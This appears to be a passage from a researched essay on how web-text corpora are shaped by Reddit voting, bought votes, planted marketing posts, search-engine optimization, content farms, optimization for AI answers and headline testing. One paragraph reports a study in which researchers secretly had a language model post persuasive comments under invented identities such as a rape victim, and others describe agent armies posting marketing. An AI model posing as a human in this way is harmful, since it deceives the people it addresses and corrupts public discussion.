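Glenski and colleagues recorded users' votes on 41,540 posts. For 30,421 of these posts (73%), the user had opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. Nearly a third of voters opened less than a fifth of the posts they voted on, while 17% opened at least four fifths.

The participants were volunteers who answered advertisements on Reddit, and a few very active people could have shifted the total. The 73% also covers all kinds of posts, so the share for links to long articles could be higher or lower. A joke can be complete in its title, and some voters may have already read an article elsewhere.

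Every one of these voters could see the title, which the person posting the link supplies and which may differ from the page's own headline. Votes are therefore a poorer guide to the page's text than they seem, because they can reward a clear summary or an opinion in the title, which the corpus leaves out.

### What one extra vote changes

If early votes attract later ones, a single early vote might change a post's final score by more than one point. Glenski and Weninger tested this on Reddit. Every two minutes, a program randomly gave the newest post on the site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It voted either immediately or after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program recorded the post's final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with comments on posts that were gaining popularity. The paper's table lists 96,486 comments, though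 its introduction gives a larger number.

| Outcome | One random upvote | One random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score of a post | 11.0% higher | 5.2% lower |
| Chance of a post reaching 2,000 | 24.6% higher | Little change |
| Average final score of a comment | Little change | 37.4% lower |
| Chance of a comment reaching 2,000 | Little change | 46.6% lower |

These are relative changes, and very few posts reach 2,000 points, so a 24.6% higher chance of doing so is still small. The averages also depend heavily on a few very high scores. The added votes made the most difference to posts that ended up with high scores anyway, while the typical post stayed at 2 or lower with or without them.

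The experiment therefore gives less reason to worry about a threshold of 3 than the headline figures suggest. Near that threshold, one stray vote matters mainly because it directly supplies half of what a post needs. Luck matters more when developers select the highest-scoring posts, as the DCLM developers did with answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive.

Those answers are comments, which are vulnerable to early downvotes. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long discussion one downvote could hide a new comment. Most comments in the experiment never received any votes, so Dolma's three-vote rule for comments probably removed many that nobody had voted on.

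In an earlier experiment on a smaller news site, Muchnik and colleagues found a different pattern for comments. An upvote significantly raised the final score, but a downvote had little effect. The Reddit result may therefore depend on how Reddit sorts and hides comments, and there is no general rule for how votes influence later votes.

Rank might not be the whole explanation, because people can also see the score and follow the crowd. Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for up to a day. Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, compared 34 programming and data-science subreddits that hid the scores with 34 similar ones that showed them. They had no data on when people voted, so the comparison can't tell us how much voters copy each other. It does give some evidence about what people write:

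- With hidden scores, 80% of posts got at least one reply, compared with 71% when scores were visible.
- Posts with hidden scores got more poor replies, on average 0.16 instead of 0.10. (A reply counted as poor if moderators deleted it or its score was 0 or less.)
- They also got fewer blocks of computer code, 0.14 instead of 0.24. Tausczik and Cupani used code as a sign of an answer that took effort.

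Tausczik and Cupani think that visible scores discourage casual replies and reward careful ones. If they're right, this adaptation helps readers, because people put in more work when others can see the result. But moderators chose whether to hide scores, and matching the subreddits on size, age and similar features may not remove every other difference. The size of the effects is also a little surprising, because half of the subreddits that hid scores did so for an hour or less.

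For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), Chan, Choi and their co-authors copied the top 100 posts of r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts, every two minutes for about 11 months, and analysed 10,000 of the posts. Recent votes and comments were among the best predictors of whether a post stayed near the top. A post with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Posts further down the feed gained comments more slowly, even when the researchers adjusted for earlier activity, and the rate dropped sharply below rank 80.

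Posts near the top also had a slightly larger share of comments that were toxic or that moderators had removed. Chan and colleagues could only observe the feed, so they can't be sure which caused which. The median score in their data was nearly 14,000, so the study has little bearing on which links reach 3 karma. It is more relevant to corpora that include Reddit comments, since people write many of their comments on posts they find through the ranking.

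### Whether a weak signal is good enough

A defender of the karma rule could accept most of this and still argue that a weak signal may be enough, because OpenAI needed votes only to filter out spam and gibberish, not to rank good pages.

Stoddard provides some support. He defined an article's quality as the score it would have received if Reddit had shown posts in random order and hidden their scores. No one had run that experiment on Reddit, so he estimated the answer from records of votes at ten-minute intervals over about two weeks. His model was

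expected votes in ten minutes = exp(position + quality + a × age + b × log score).

Position is the advantage of a particular place in the list, and the model estimates the numbers a and b from the data. The same article appears at different positions and ages, so the model can separate the article's own appeal from the effect of its rank.

Stoddard first tested the model on an experiment where some listeners saw songs ranked by downloads and others saw them in random order. Given only the ranked lists, the model explained 80% of the variation in downloads under random order. He then applied the model to five subreddits, where the correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.75 on r/todayilearned. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two put articles in exactly the same order. Mediocre articles rarely became the most popular.

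This holds only for articles that got a reasonable amount of attention. On r/pics, three quarters of pictures never entered the top 100, and Stoddard couldn't estimate the quality of posts that vanished so quickly. Reddit seems to overlook many good posts but to promote relatively few bad ones, which is roughly what a developer would want from a spam filter.

A made-up example shows why such a filter can work. Suppose people post 100 links, 20 to spam and 80 to decent pages, and 2% of the spam links and 40% of the decent ones get the two votes they need. On average, 0.4 spam links and 32 decent ones pass, so the share of spam falls from 20% to about 1%. The filter also discards 60% of the decent pages, but a developer with plenty of links can accept that loss.

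When people copy other votes or vote without opening the link, some pages are lost. This seems a minor problem for the developer of a language model, who has plenty of other text. It matters more if the corpus is meant to be a sample of human behaviour, because the losses probably aren't close to random. About a third of Olson's ignored posts were in smaller subreddits, where few people vote on anything. A page about an obscure craft may be seen by only five people and need upvotes from two of them.

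Stoddard uses "quality" to mean only how much a post appeals to Reddit voters once the distortion of rank is removed. Even votes free of that distortion would give a quantilizer's designer pages that a particular audience enjoyed, with no assurance that anyone should act on them.

### Bought votes and planted posts

The example also assumed that spam seldom gets votes. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) quotes a seller who charges $0.02 per upvote. At that price, the two votes a link needs to reach 3 karma cost four cents. This is only one seller's advertised price, and Reddit may cancel the votes. But if all the spammers in the example bought two votes each and kept them, 20 spam links would pass alongside 32 decent pages, and spam would make up about 38% of the result, nearly twice its share before filtering.

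Marketers have a new reason to do this, because AI chatbots often cite Reddit. In 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental treatments, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these products were posting there to influence chatbots' answers (Koebler 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

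The posts are hard to recognise as advertising. Jacobs's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* quotes a moderator who described vague questions about whether vitamin D is worth the hype. People have strong opinions about this, so the discussion grows, and the company can mention its brand in the replies. The accounts have ordinary-looking histories, and some belong to real people who receive money or other rewards for taking part. The posts are meant to attract engagement, so a filter that selects for high engagement could favour these discussions.

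In The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), the marketer Shanzila Ahmed describes her company's work writing Reddit posts for brands. ChatGPT has cited some of these posts within a day. Some of her customers have also benefited from new subreddits on their own subjects, which makes the marketer a moderator. Reddit relies on moderators to remove spam, and they made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025.

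Software can now produce the posts as well. Search Engine Journal's *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm* describes a company, RedRover, that advertised "an army of agents" to publish blog articles and Reddit posts. An academic experiment had already shown that AI accounts could join a serious discussion without readers knowing. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions, disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly used a language model to write comments there for several months to test how persuasive it was. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, some under invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. People who upvoted these comments may have been sincere, but they were wrong about who had written them.

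Reddit reports that it revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes and removes about 100,000 automated accounts a day (PPC Land, 2026). It asks an account to prove that a human runs it only when the account already looks suspicious. Reddit also said that improved automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in early 2026, and that users saw 20% less spam. According to The Star, the drop was relative to the same period a year earlier, but according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, it was relative to the previous three months.

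In one half-yearly report, Reddit counted about 154 million posts and comments that moderators or staff had removed or their authors had deleted, roughly 840,000 a day. The 25,000 would be about 3% of that. Neither figure includes spam that nobody noticed, and the marketing that r/biohackers complained about is designed to escape detection. Such marketing is also likely to be concentrated in subjects where someone has a product to sell. A model trained on this text could therefore give a poor account of how people choose supplements, even if its account of how they argue about films is fairly accurate.

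The recent activity came too late to affect WebText, whose links end in December 2017, or OpenWebText2, which ends in April 2020. People were buying votes and promoting products on Reddit before then, but they wanted to attract human visitors. Most of the new campaigns seem to target chatbots that look up Reddit posts while answering a question, so the posts don't need to be in any training corpus. The posts can still end up in a training corpus if a later crawl or a licensed copy of Reddit includes them.

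Search Engine Journal expects the tactic to fail eventually, as paid links did once Google learned to discount them. That may well happen on Reddit, but a corpus keeps the text as it was when copied, even if the site later removes it. Ahmed responds to removals by publishing new posts at regular intervals, so that some are always up.

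## How search ranking changes what people write

Marketers plant posts on Reddit so that people and chatbots will find their products, but most web pages depend on search engines to be found. Reddit users usually vote on links to pages written by strangers, who may never learn of the votes. An author can, however, see where a page ranks in search results, edit it, and check whether its rank has changed. Search ranking therefore selects among existing pages and also gives authors a reason to change them.

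### One page about headphones

Suppose a music lover publishes a review of the six pairs of headphones he has owned. When someone searches for "best headphones", the search engine applies a ranking function, a formula that scores how well each page fits the query, and lists the highest-scoring pages first. As with Reddit posts, the few at the top get most of the visitors. Advertisers pay to reach these visitors, and shops pay the author a commission when a reader follows an affiliate link and buys something.

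The review ranks 40th and earns nothing. Search engines keep most details of their ranking functions secret, so the author studies the pages at the top. Their headings repeat phrases that people search for, such as "best headphones under $100". They start with several paragraphs on how to choose headphones, then list a dozen models, each with two sentences of description and a link to Amazon. He copies this arrangement and expands his list from six pairs to twelve, including some he has never worn. He cuts the story of how one pair survived two winters, because none of the top pages has anything like it.

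Once thousands of authors have done the same, these features no longer help the search engine tell good pages from bad ones. Its engineers change the ranking function, some pages drop, and the authors study the new top results.

Researchers distinguish "black-hat" edits, such as spam, from "white-hat" edits, which *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) defines as ones that do not degrade a document's quality or otherwise harm search. The headphone page is hard to classify because none of the changes is spam, but the page has lost the only part that nobody else could have written.

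### Competitions for first place

The effect of ranking on writing is difficult to study on a live search engine, where pages, queries and the ranking function all change at once. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, instead ran a contest among 52 students on a course about search. For each of 31 queries, five or six students wrote competing documents of up to 150 words, all starting from the same example. A program ranked the documents, and the students could then see the ranking and each other's texts and revise their own before the next round. The contest ran for eight rounds, and high ranks counted towards course grades. The students didn't know what the program measured. They could borrow passages from each other, but a complete copy was ranked last.

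Losing documents gradually came to resemble the winners. Raifer and colleagues studied documents that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, and measured features such as the share of query words they contained. Whether a document began above or below the recent winners on a given feature, it tended to move towards them. The researchers could also predict which loser would win next without using the ranking function, based only on how each document had changed and how similar it was to the last winner. Their classifier classified 87.8% of documents correctly, compared with 75.3% for predicting that every loser would lose again.

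Raifer and colleagues also give a game-theoretic reason for imitation. Suppose documents differ only in length, and the ranking score rises up to some best length and falls beyond it. Writers know this but don't know the best length. A page of 500 words then loses to a page of 1,500. The best length can't be 500 words or less, because the score would then fall from 500 to 1,500 and the shorter page would have won. So the loser has nothing to gain by shortening her page, but might gain by lengthening it towards the winner's. Going beyond 1,500 words might also work, but it takes more editing, and the model attaches a small penalty to every change.

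In the formal version, an author earns one point for each round she wins, minus her editing costs. Let U_i be author i's total, s_i her strategy, and s_−i the strategies of everyone else. Her regret is

max_x U_i(x, s_−i) − U_i(s_i, s_−i),

where x ranges over all the strategies she could have used. This is the gap between what she got and the most she could have got if she had known the ranking function. Raifer and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium in which every author makes her worst possible regret as small as she can. In this equilibrium, losers move closer to the last winner, and the winner changes nothing.

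Effective ranking functions are usually more complicated than this, and the one in the contest was too. But the argument is about authors who can't see the function, so it may still hold if they believe the function is similar to this one. A bigger limitation is that each contest concerned a single query. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) considers authors who want to rank for several queries, as many real sites do, and then an equilibrium need not exist.

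Imitation is more worrying when the top document is poor. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021) tested this with 100 students in 240 five-round contests. In most contests, the researchers wrote a document themselves and ranked it first, regardless of the score it deserved. One query was "barbados", from someone looking for information on the island's history.

| Planted top document | Effect on the students' documents |
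|---|---|
| Covers one sub-topic, such as the flag of Barbados | Became more similar to the planted document |
| Contains the query word but doesn't answer the request (a piece about pirates) | Relevance, as judged by human annotators, fell sharply |
| Relevant but very short, about 30 words on average | Became much shorter for four rounds, then slightly longer |
| Relevant but without the query word (it calls the island "Bimshire") | Used fewer query words at first, then more again |

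The last result is the most surprising. The students knew that search engines look for the words in the query, but they removed those words when the top document didn't contain them. Goren and colleagues compare this to an information cascade in economics, where the first people to choose know little and choose badly, and later people treat that choice as evidence and disregard their own knowledge.

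The students partly corrected themselves. The program still rewarded query words, so students who had removed them tended to drop in the ranking, and by the last round or two students were putting them back. No one pins a bad document to the top of a real search engine, and Goren and colleagues see no reason why a search company would. But the ranking function may be biased, and then authors who follow the bias rise in the ranking, with no drop to warn them. In a separate set of contests, the researchers planted no documents and altered the ranking function to favour one sub-topic. The students' wording moved towards that sub-topic even more strongly than when they had a planted document to copy.

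AI systems that compete in this way also imitate the winner. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that this happens in contests among people, among people working with AI agents, and among AI agents alone, and that it makes a collection of documents less diverse. In an experiment in *RLRF* (2025), an agent trained on ranking feedback started with an advantage over untrained agents, but the advantage had shrunk by round 30 as all the agents moved towards similar, highly relevant documents.

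These contests were small and gave quick, clear feedback, so we can't use them to estimate how fast the web converges. They do suggest that a thousand pages about headphones may contain much less information than the opinions of a thousand people. Even a sensible ranking rule can have this effect. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that listing pages in order of their probable relevance can be sub-optimal once authors respond to the ranking, partly because it can reduce the range of subjects they cover.

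### Demand Media and the Panda update

At Demand Media, a Californian company founded in 2006, software chose what freelancers wrote about. In WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*, the journalist Daniel Roth explains that an algorithm looked for phrases that many people searched for, that advertisers paid well to appear beside, and that few pages covered. In his example, it picked "cake" and "butterfly". A second algorithm found longer searches that contained both, and proofreaders, who earned eight cents a headline, turned these into "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelancer then wrote the article for $15 and a copy editor checked it for $2.50, which brought the total cost to less than $18.

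The algorithm relied on bulk data that the company had bought from search engines, internet providers and marketing firms, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* Editors had previously chosen the subjects, and Roth said the algorithm's titles turned out to be worth five times as much as theirs.

By the second quarter of 2010, Demand Media was producing more than 5,700 articles and videos a day, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. The company depended on Google for both visitors and money. According to its filing to go public, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Demand Media’s IPO*, about 40% of page views on its own sites came from search engines, and 26% of its revenue in the first half of 2010 came from advertising arrangements with Google.

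The same article gives an example from eHow, the company's largest site, which had three articles on applying for a credit card online. Two had the same title, but the text of all three differed. A reader needs only one, but people word the search in different ways, and a page for each wording could attract more visitors. In a corpus, it would look as if three people had independently thought the subject worth explaining. A filter that removes pages with overlapping wording would probably keep all three.

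McGee's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update* quotes Amit Singhal, who was in charge of Google's ranking. Singhal said that the spam team had handled random gibberish, but the problem had moved to shallow text that was "somewhat more like written prose". A filter for gibberish doesn't remove such pages, and many corpus filters probably don't either.

In February 2011 Google changed its ranking function in an update called Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) says the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. The update ranked sites lower if they copied from others or added little value, and higher if they had original research, reporting and analysis. In April, Google (2011) extended it to English-language users worldwide and in some cases began to count which sites users had blocked. These additions affected about 2% of American queries.

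Demand Media largely escaped the February update, but traffic to eHow fell sharply after the one in April, according to Nieman Lab's *Demand Media*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*, visitor numbers dropped by almost a quarter between January and July 2011, from 75.5 million to slightly less than 57 million. Accounts of the company's decline often treat the two updates as one.

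Demand Media responded by removing thousands of redundant articles, requiring writers to know their subjects, and halving its spending on cheap how-to articles. In *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (Mangalindan, 2011), freelancers said available assignments had dropped from tens of thousands a day to 500 or fewer. The company also moved towards videos, photos and humour that people would share on social networks. Audience data still guided what it made, but more of the audience was now on Facebook. The recovery didn't last, and by September 2013 eHow had 46.3 million American visitors a month, down from 70.5 million in March 2011, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*.

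Panda shows that a search engine can make mass-produced writing unprofitable within months. But some existing articles stayed online, where a crawler could still copy them. The choice of subjects also matters for anyone who treats web text as a sample of human interests, because Demand Media left out questions that people cared about if advertisers wouldn't pay to appear beside the answers.

### A year of product reviews

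For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues searched for the best product in each of 7,392 categories, using queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". From August 2022 to September 2023, usually about every two weeks, they saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results.

For comparison, they used ClueWeb22B, a collection of the 200 million most popular web pages, and ChatNoir, a research search engine that covers it. ChatNoir matches the words of a query to the words on a page and ignores most other signals that commercial search engines use.

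| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classified as reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb22B as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |
| ChatNoir results | 18% | 39% |
| Google results, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
| DuckDuckGo results | 41% | 59% |
| Bing results | 42% | 59% |

Most of the jump from 2.35% to 18% probably comes from the subject, since searches for products return pages that sell them. The further rise to between 29% and 42% could mean that authors successfully optimize for commercial search engines, or that these engines are better at finding reviews or have more reviews to choose from. Bevendorff and colleagues mention all these possibilities but can't distinguish between them with their data.

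They then compared pages at different ranks. On average, higher-ranked pages:

- had more affiliate links (a correlation with rank of −0.99, where rank 1 is the top)
- had longer main text (−0.98)
- had more headings in relation to the number of paragraphs
- were easier to read, but more repetitive.

This fits much of the headphone example, but not all of it. Higher-ranked pages repeated the words of their headings less often in the text, although Bevendorff and colleagues had expected the top pages to repeat them throughout. After looking at some pages, they suggest that the headings were full of search phrases but had become generic, with only a little filler under each product.

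The correlations are close to 1 partly because they average all pages at each rank, which hides the large differences between individual pages. None of these features can predict where a particular page will rank. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a site that already ranks well has more reason to add affiliate links. Repetitiveness is a rough measure of quality, because Bevendorff and colleagues mostly measured it by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. That ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, even if the writing is equally good.

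Their classification of sites is easier to interpret. Among the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results, they counted 14 shops, 14 magazines, 7 "review farms" that produced superficial reviews in bulk, 4 spam sites, and only one site that seriously tested products. Spam and review farms made up about 37% of the most frequent sites on Bing and 45% on DuckDuckGo. The two researchers who classified the sites agreed on only 76% of them, and disagreed most often about whether a site was a review farm or a magazine. Several magazines had added a section of low-quality reviews to an otherwise respectable site.

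Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. Spam sites often vanished from the results within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages fell. That number rose gradually between updates. Bing reduced its number of these links by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though it remained high. By the end of the study, Google's results seemed to contain somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start. Over the same period, text in the results of all three search engines became more repetitive.

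Product reviews are unusually commercial, which is the main limit on generalizing from the study to the rest of the web. Few people earn commissions from writing about mathematics or their families. Simpler kinds of optimization are much more common. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO, but this includes pages whose owners have only installed a plugin that fills in descriptions for search engines. The two findings together therefore don't show that 80% of the web resembles the headphone page.

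### What readers gain

Much of SEO is good editing. If the hobbyist from the first section had called her guide to mending a puncture "A wet Sunday in Leeds", hardly anyone with a flat tyre would find it. A plain title, an answer near the top and a heading for each step help readers as much as they help search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues call SEO a double-edged sword because it makes good pages easier to find but also pushes up bad ones.

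Even content farms were sometimes useful. Roth thought none of Demand Media's work was great and some was worthless, but he praised its seven steps for getting rid of wasps in a swimming pool. If nobody else had explained this, the algorithm had found a topic that other sites didn't cover.

Bevendorff and colleagues describe a user study of medical websites in which people judged pages more optimized for search as showing less expertise. That could be because weaker sites put more effort into optimization, or because the style itself seems less expert.

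Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the text is for. Someone who wants a model to give clear instructions may be happy with thousands of guides that follow the same pattern. But someone designing a quantilizer wants to know what ordinary people would do about a puncture, including those who would patch it badly, take the bike to a shop or walk home. Pages written for the query "how to fix a puncture" are likely to leave those people out.

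### Writing for AI answers

Many searches now return an AI-written answer with links to a few sources. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing or editing pages so that AI systems cite them or use their content in these answers. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 related studies.

The study that introduced the term, by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2024, used 10,000 queries. For each one, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old, write an answer from the top five Google results. They then rewrote one of the five pages and measured how its share of the answer changed. They calculated this share by counting the words that the answer attributed to the page, giving later words less weight.

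| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Repeat keywords | 17.7% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% |
| Add quotations | 27.2% |

Repeating keywords, an old SEO tactic, slightly lowered a page's share. Adding quotations raised it by about 41%, a result people have since repeated as a promise of 40% more visibility in chatbots. Because the five pages' shares add up to 100%, a page can gain only if others lose. When the researchers added citations, the page in fifth place gained 115% on average and the page in first place lost 30%.

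Adding quotations, figures and references often improves a page, but the experiment did not strictly require the additions to be true, so its result gives careless writers a reason to invent them. Martinez also describes a study of questions with conflicting evidence, in which models strongly favored pages that addressed the question directly. This often mattered more than signs of credibility, such as scientific references.

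The larger problem is that the rewritten page was always one of the five that the model saw. On the open web, an AI system first has to search and then find the page. Martinez writes the chance of a citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(system searches) × P(page found, if it searches) × P(page cited, if found).

In one study he reviews, ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8% of runs, so the first factor, the chance of a search, was about 0.42. Suppose a page then has a 10% chance of being found and a 30% chance of being cited once found. Its overall chance of being cited is about 1.3%. If a rewrite raises the chance of citation once found to 42% but lowers the chance of being found to 7%, the overall chance is about 1.2%. A test like Aggarwal's would show a 40% gain even though the page's overall chance of being cited hasn't risen.

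SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries, included the search step. Rewriting the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results and reduced citations by about 6%. C-SEO Bench, a 2025 test, tried a range of methods in several subject areas. Only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and subject gave a significant improvement, and none of those involved answering questions.

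Evidence about actual visitors is scarce. After one website's owners optimized some of its pages, visits from ChatGPT to the whole site rose by a factor of 5.7. But visits to the pages they hadn't changed also rose, by a factor of 3.5, because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that optimization multiplied visits by 1.82. Even this estimate is uncertain, given the results of applying the same analysis to an earlier period, before any optimization. Martinez concludes that no technique in the studies he reviewed has a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether AI systems find a page or on what users do afterwards.

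GEO may still change the web, because authors respond to what they believe works, even if they are wrong. The students who removed "barbados" from their documents, for example, were wrong about what works. In C-SEO Bench, the gains shrank as more authors adopted the same methods. If that happens on the web, authors may end up with about as many citations as before, while crawlers collect the rewritten pages.

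## How headline testing selects for clicks

People who see a page in search results often decide from the headline whether to open it. Many publishers therefore test several headlines on live readers and keep the one that gets the most clicks. For one publisher, researchers can also see the headlines it rejected.

### What makes a headline clickbait

A clickbait headline withholds the fact that the reader wants, so that clicking is the only way to get it. Suppose a bicycle shop has compared ways of finding a puncture, and a news site could publish the story under either of these headlines:

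- Washing-up liquid is quickest way to find a puncture, bike shop's test shows
- A Bike Shop Tested Nine Ways To Find A Puncture. The Winner Was Under The Sink.

The first headline gives readers the answer, so they may not need the article. The second leaves the answer to the article. It uses forward reference, which means mentioning something that only the article will identify. Headlines often do this with words such as "this" and "she".

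People also use "clickbait" for a chatty, excitable style, or for any text optimized for clicks. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) separates these two meanings and notes that a *New York Times* headline can be very effective without the chatty style. A headline test selects for clicks, so it favours that style only where it gets more of them.

### How a test works

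In an A/B test, a publisher shows different versions of something to randomly chosen people and compares their reactions. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, describe how the *Washington Post* tested headlines with software from the company Chartbeat:

1. Journalists write two or more headlines for the same article.
2. The software shows each visitor one of them at random. A cookie ensures that the visitor keeps seeing the same one.
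3. For each headline, the software divides the number of clicks by the number of people who saw it. This is the click rate.
4. The test ends once the software is 95% confident that one headline is ahead. If that hasn't happened after 20 minutes, the headline with the highest click rate wins anyway.
5. From then on, every visitor sees the winner.

The newspaper started 8,972 of these tests between March 2021 and December 2022.

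A crawler that copies the page a week later will usually record only the winning headline, and one that arrives during the test still gets only one version. Either way, the crawl misses the range of headlines that editors first wrote, and nothing on the page shows that there was a test. In the earlier example, anyone who had saved the eight rejected puncture articles could restore the full set of ten, but usually only the publisher could restore a full set of tested headlines.

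A web address can hint at an article's earlier headline, because many publishers form the address from an early version. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) used a dataset from the broadcaster ABC News Australia in which some recent headlines did not match those on the site. Editors may have switched to versions that performed better, or the dataset's compilers may have taken the wording from the web addresses, which might not have matched the original headlines.

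### The Upworthy archive

Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012, tested every article it published, and its later owner gave the records to researchers. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015. The tests compared 150,817 "packages", each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short description. Upworthy showed them to visitors about 538 million times and got 8.2 million clicks.

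Upworthy's writers looked for material already online that they thought could be more popular with better promotion, and built a new article around it. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and tested only the most promising. The average test had between four and five packages, so editors rejected most of the proposed headlines before any reader saw them, based on a guess about what readers would click.

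Editors watched the clicks come in and stopped the test when they thought they had enough information. If they didn't like the results, they could change the packages and run another test. They sometimes published a package that hadn't come first.

In *Author Correction* (2024), Matias and colleagues report that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, were probably not properly randomized. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a system that stored copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic seems to have served one package at a time. They advise researchers to exclude these tests when studying cause and effect. Several of the best-known studies of the archive came out before this warning.

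### Do negative words get more clicks?

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 Upworthy tests that compared at least two headlines for the same story. They used a dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive words, such as "love" and "beautiful". In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

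These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so 10,000 views would yield about 142 clicks instead of 139. Sad words also raised the click rate, while joyful words lowered it. Robertson and colleagues had expected angry and fearful words to attract clicks, but they found no clear effect for angry words, and fearful words lowered the rate. They suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people share a story in public than when they read it in private.

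An effect of 2.3% would be hard to notice in a single test. According to *LOLA* (2024), a paper on using language models in headline experiments, the average Upworthy package got about 54 clicks. A headline with a click rate 2.3% higher would get about 1.25 more. The difference between two counts of this size typically varies by about 10.5 clicks through chance alone, so the chance that the better headline wins is roughly

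P(win) ≈ Φ(1.25 / 10.5) ≈ 0.55,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. If two headlines differed only by this effect, the negative one would win about 55% of the time instead of 50%. Thousands of tests would make a collection of headlines somewhat gloomier, but many cheerful ones would survive.

Some headlines for the same story differ far more than this. In one test from the archive, for a story about a girl answering questions on some cartoons, a headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, while "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" had 0.83%. Both contain a negative word, so the difference came from something else or from chance.

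Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, tried to predict which headline would win a test from several features of its wording. Headlines tended to get more clicks if they were longer or contained negative words or words such as "I" and "she", and fewer if they contained "we". Positive words had no significant effect. Even with all these features, the model picked the winner in only 54.4% of 24,333 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy was higher when the two click rates were further apart, but never above 58.3%.

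In *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025) repeated the analysis by Robertson and colleagues and got the same numbers. They then had two language models judge the tone of whole headlines, because scoring words with a dictionary can easily go wrong, for example by counting "pretty" as positive in "pretty awful". Negativity still increased clicks, but positivity no longer reduced them. All of this work uses the same archive, so it can confirm what happened at Upworthy but not that other sites' readers behave the same way. It also shares the archive's randomization problem, though it's hard to see why that would favour negative headlines.

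*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 other news platforms and finds no average effect of negative wording. The effect varied greatly between platforms, and differences in content didn't explain the variation. Five further experiments with 8,369 people suggest that the effect depends on what readers want. People looking for credible news tended to see negative language as manipulative and were less interested in the story, while the same language could make it more appealing to people seeking entertainment.

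This is better evidence about the web as a whole than anything from Upworthy because it covers so many sites. It suggests that headline testing doesn't push all news in one direction. Each site's tests select for its own audience's taste, so the average effect can be zero even when selection on individual sites is strong. A corpus may still tilt one way if a few large outlets dominate it, as they did in OpenWebText.

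Testing can also move headlines away from journalists' taste. In the *Washington Post* tests, simpler headlines tended to get more clicks, although the relationship was very weak (a correlation of 0.055 between the difference in simplicity and the difference in click rate). In a separate experiment, Shulman and colleagues found that members of the public chose simple headlines more often and remembered them better, while professional writers, including journalists, showed no such preference. A newspaper that tests its headlines may therefore publish plainer ones than its staff would have picked.

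### Does withholding the answer work?

Upworthy's founders had an early success with a video of a man named Zach Wahls talking about family. They replaced the original caption, which gave only his name and subject, with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video attracted 17 million views. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) recounts this story but also collects nine earlier experimental results on whether such headlines beat plain summaries. Two were significantly positive, three significantly negative, and four showed no clear effect. In a test by the Engaging News Project, a research project on online news, headlines with forward references did no better than traditional ones, and headlines that asked a question lowered people's expectations of the story.

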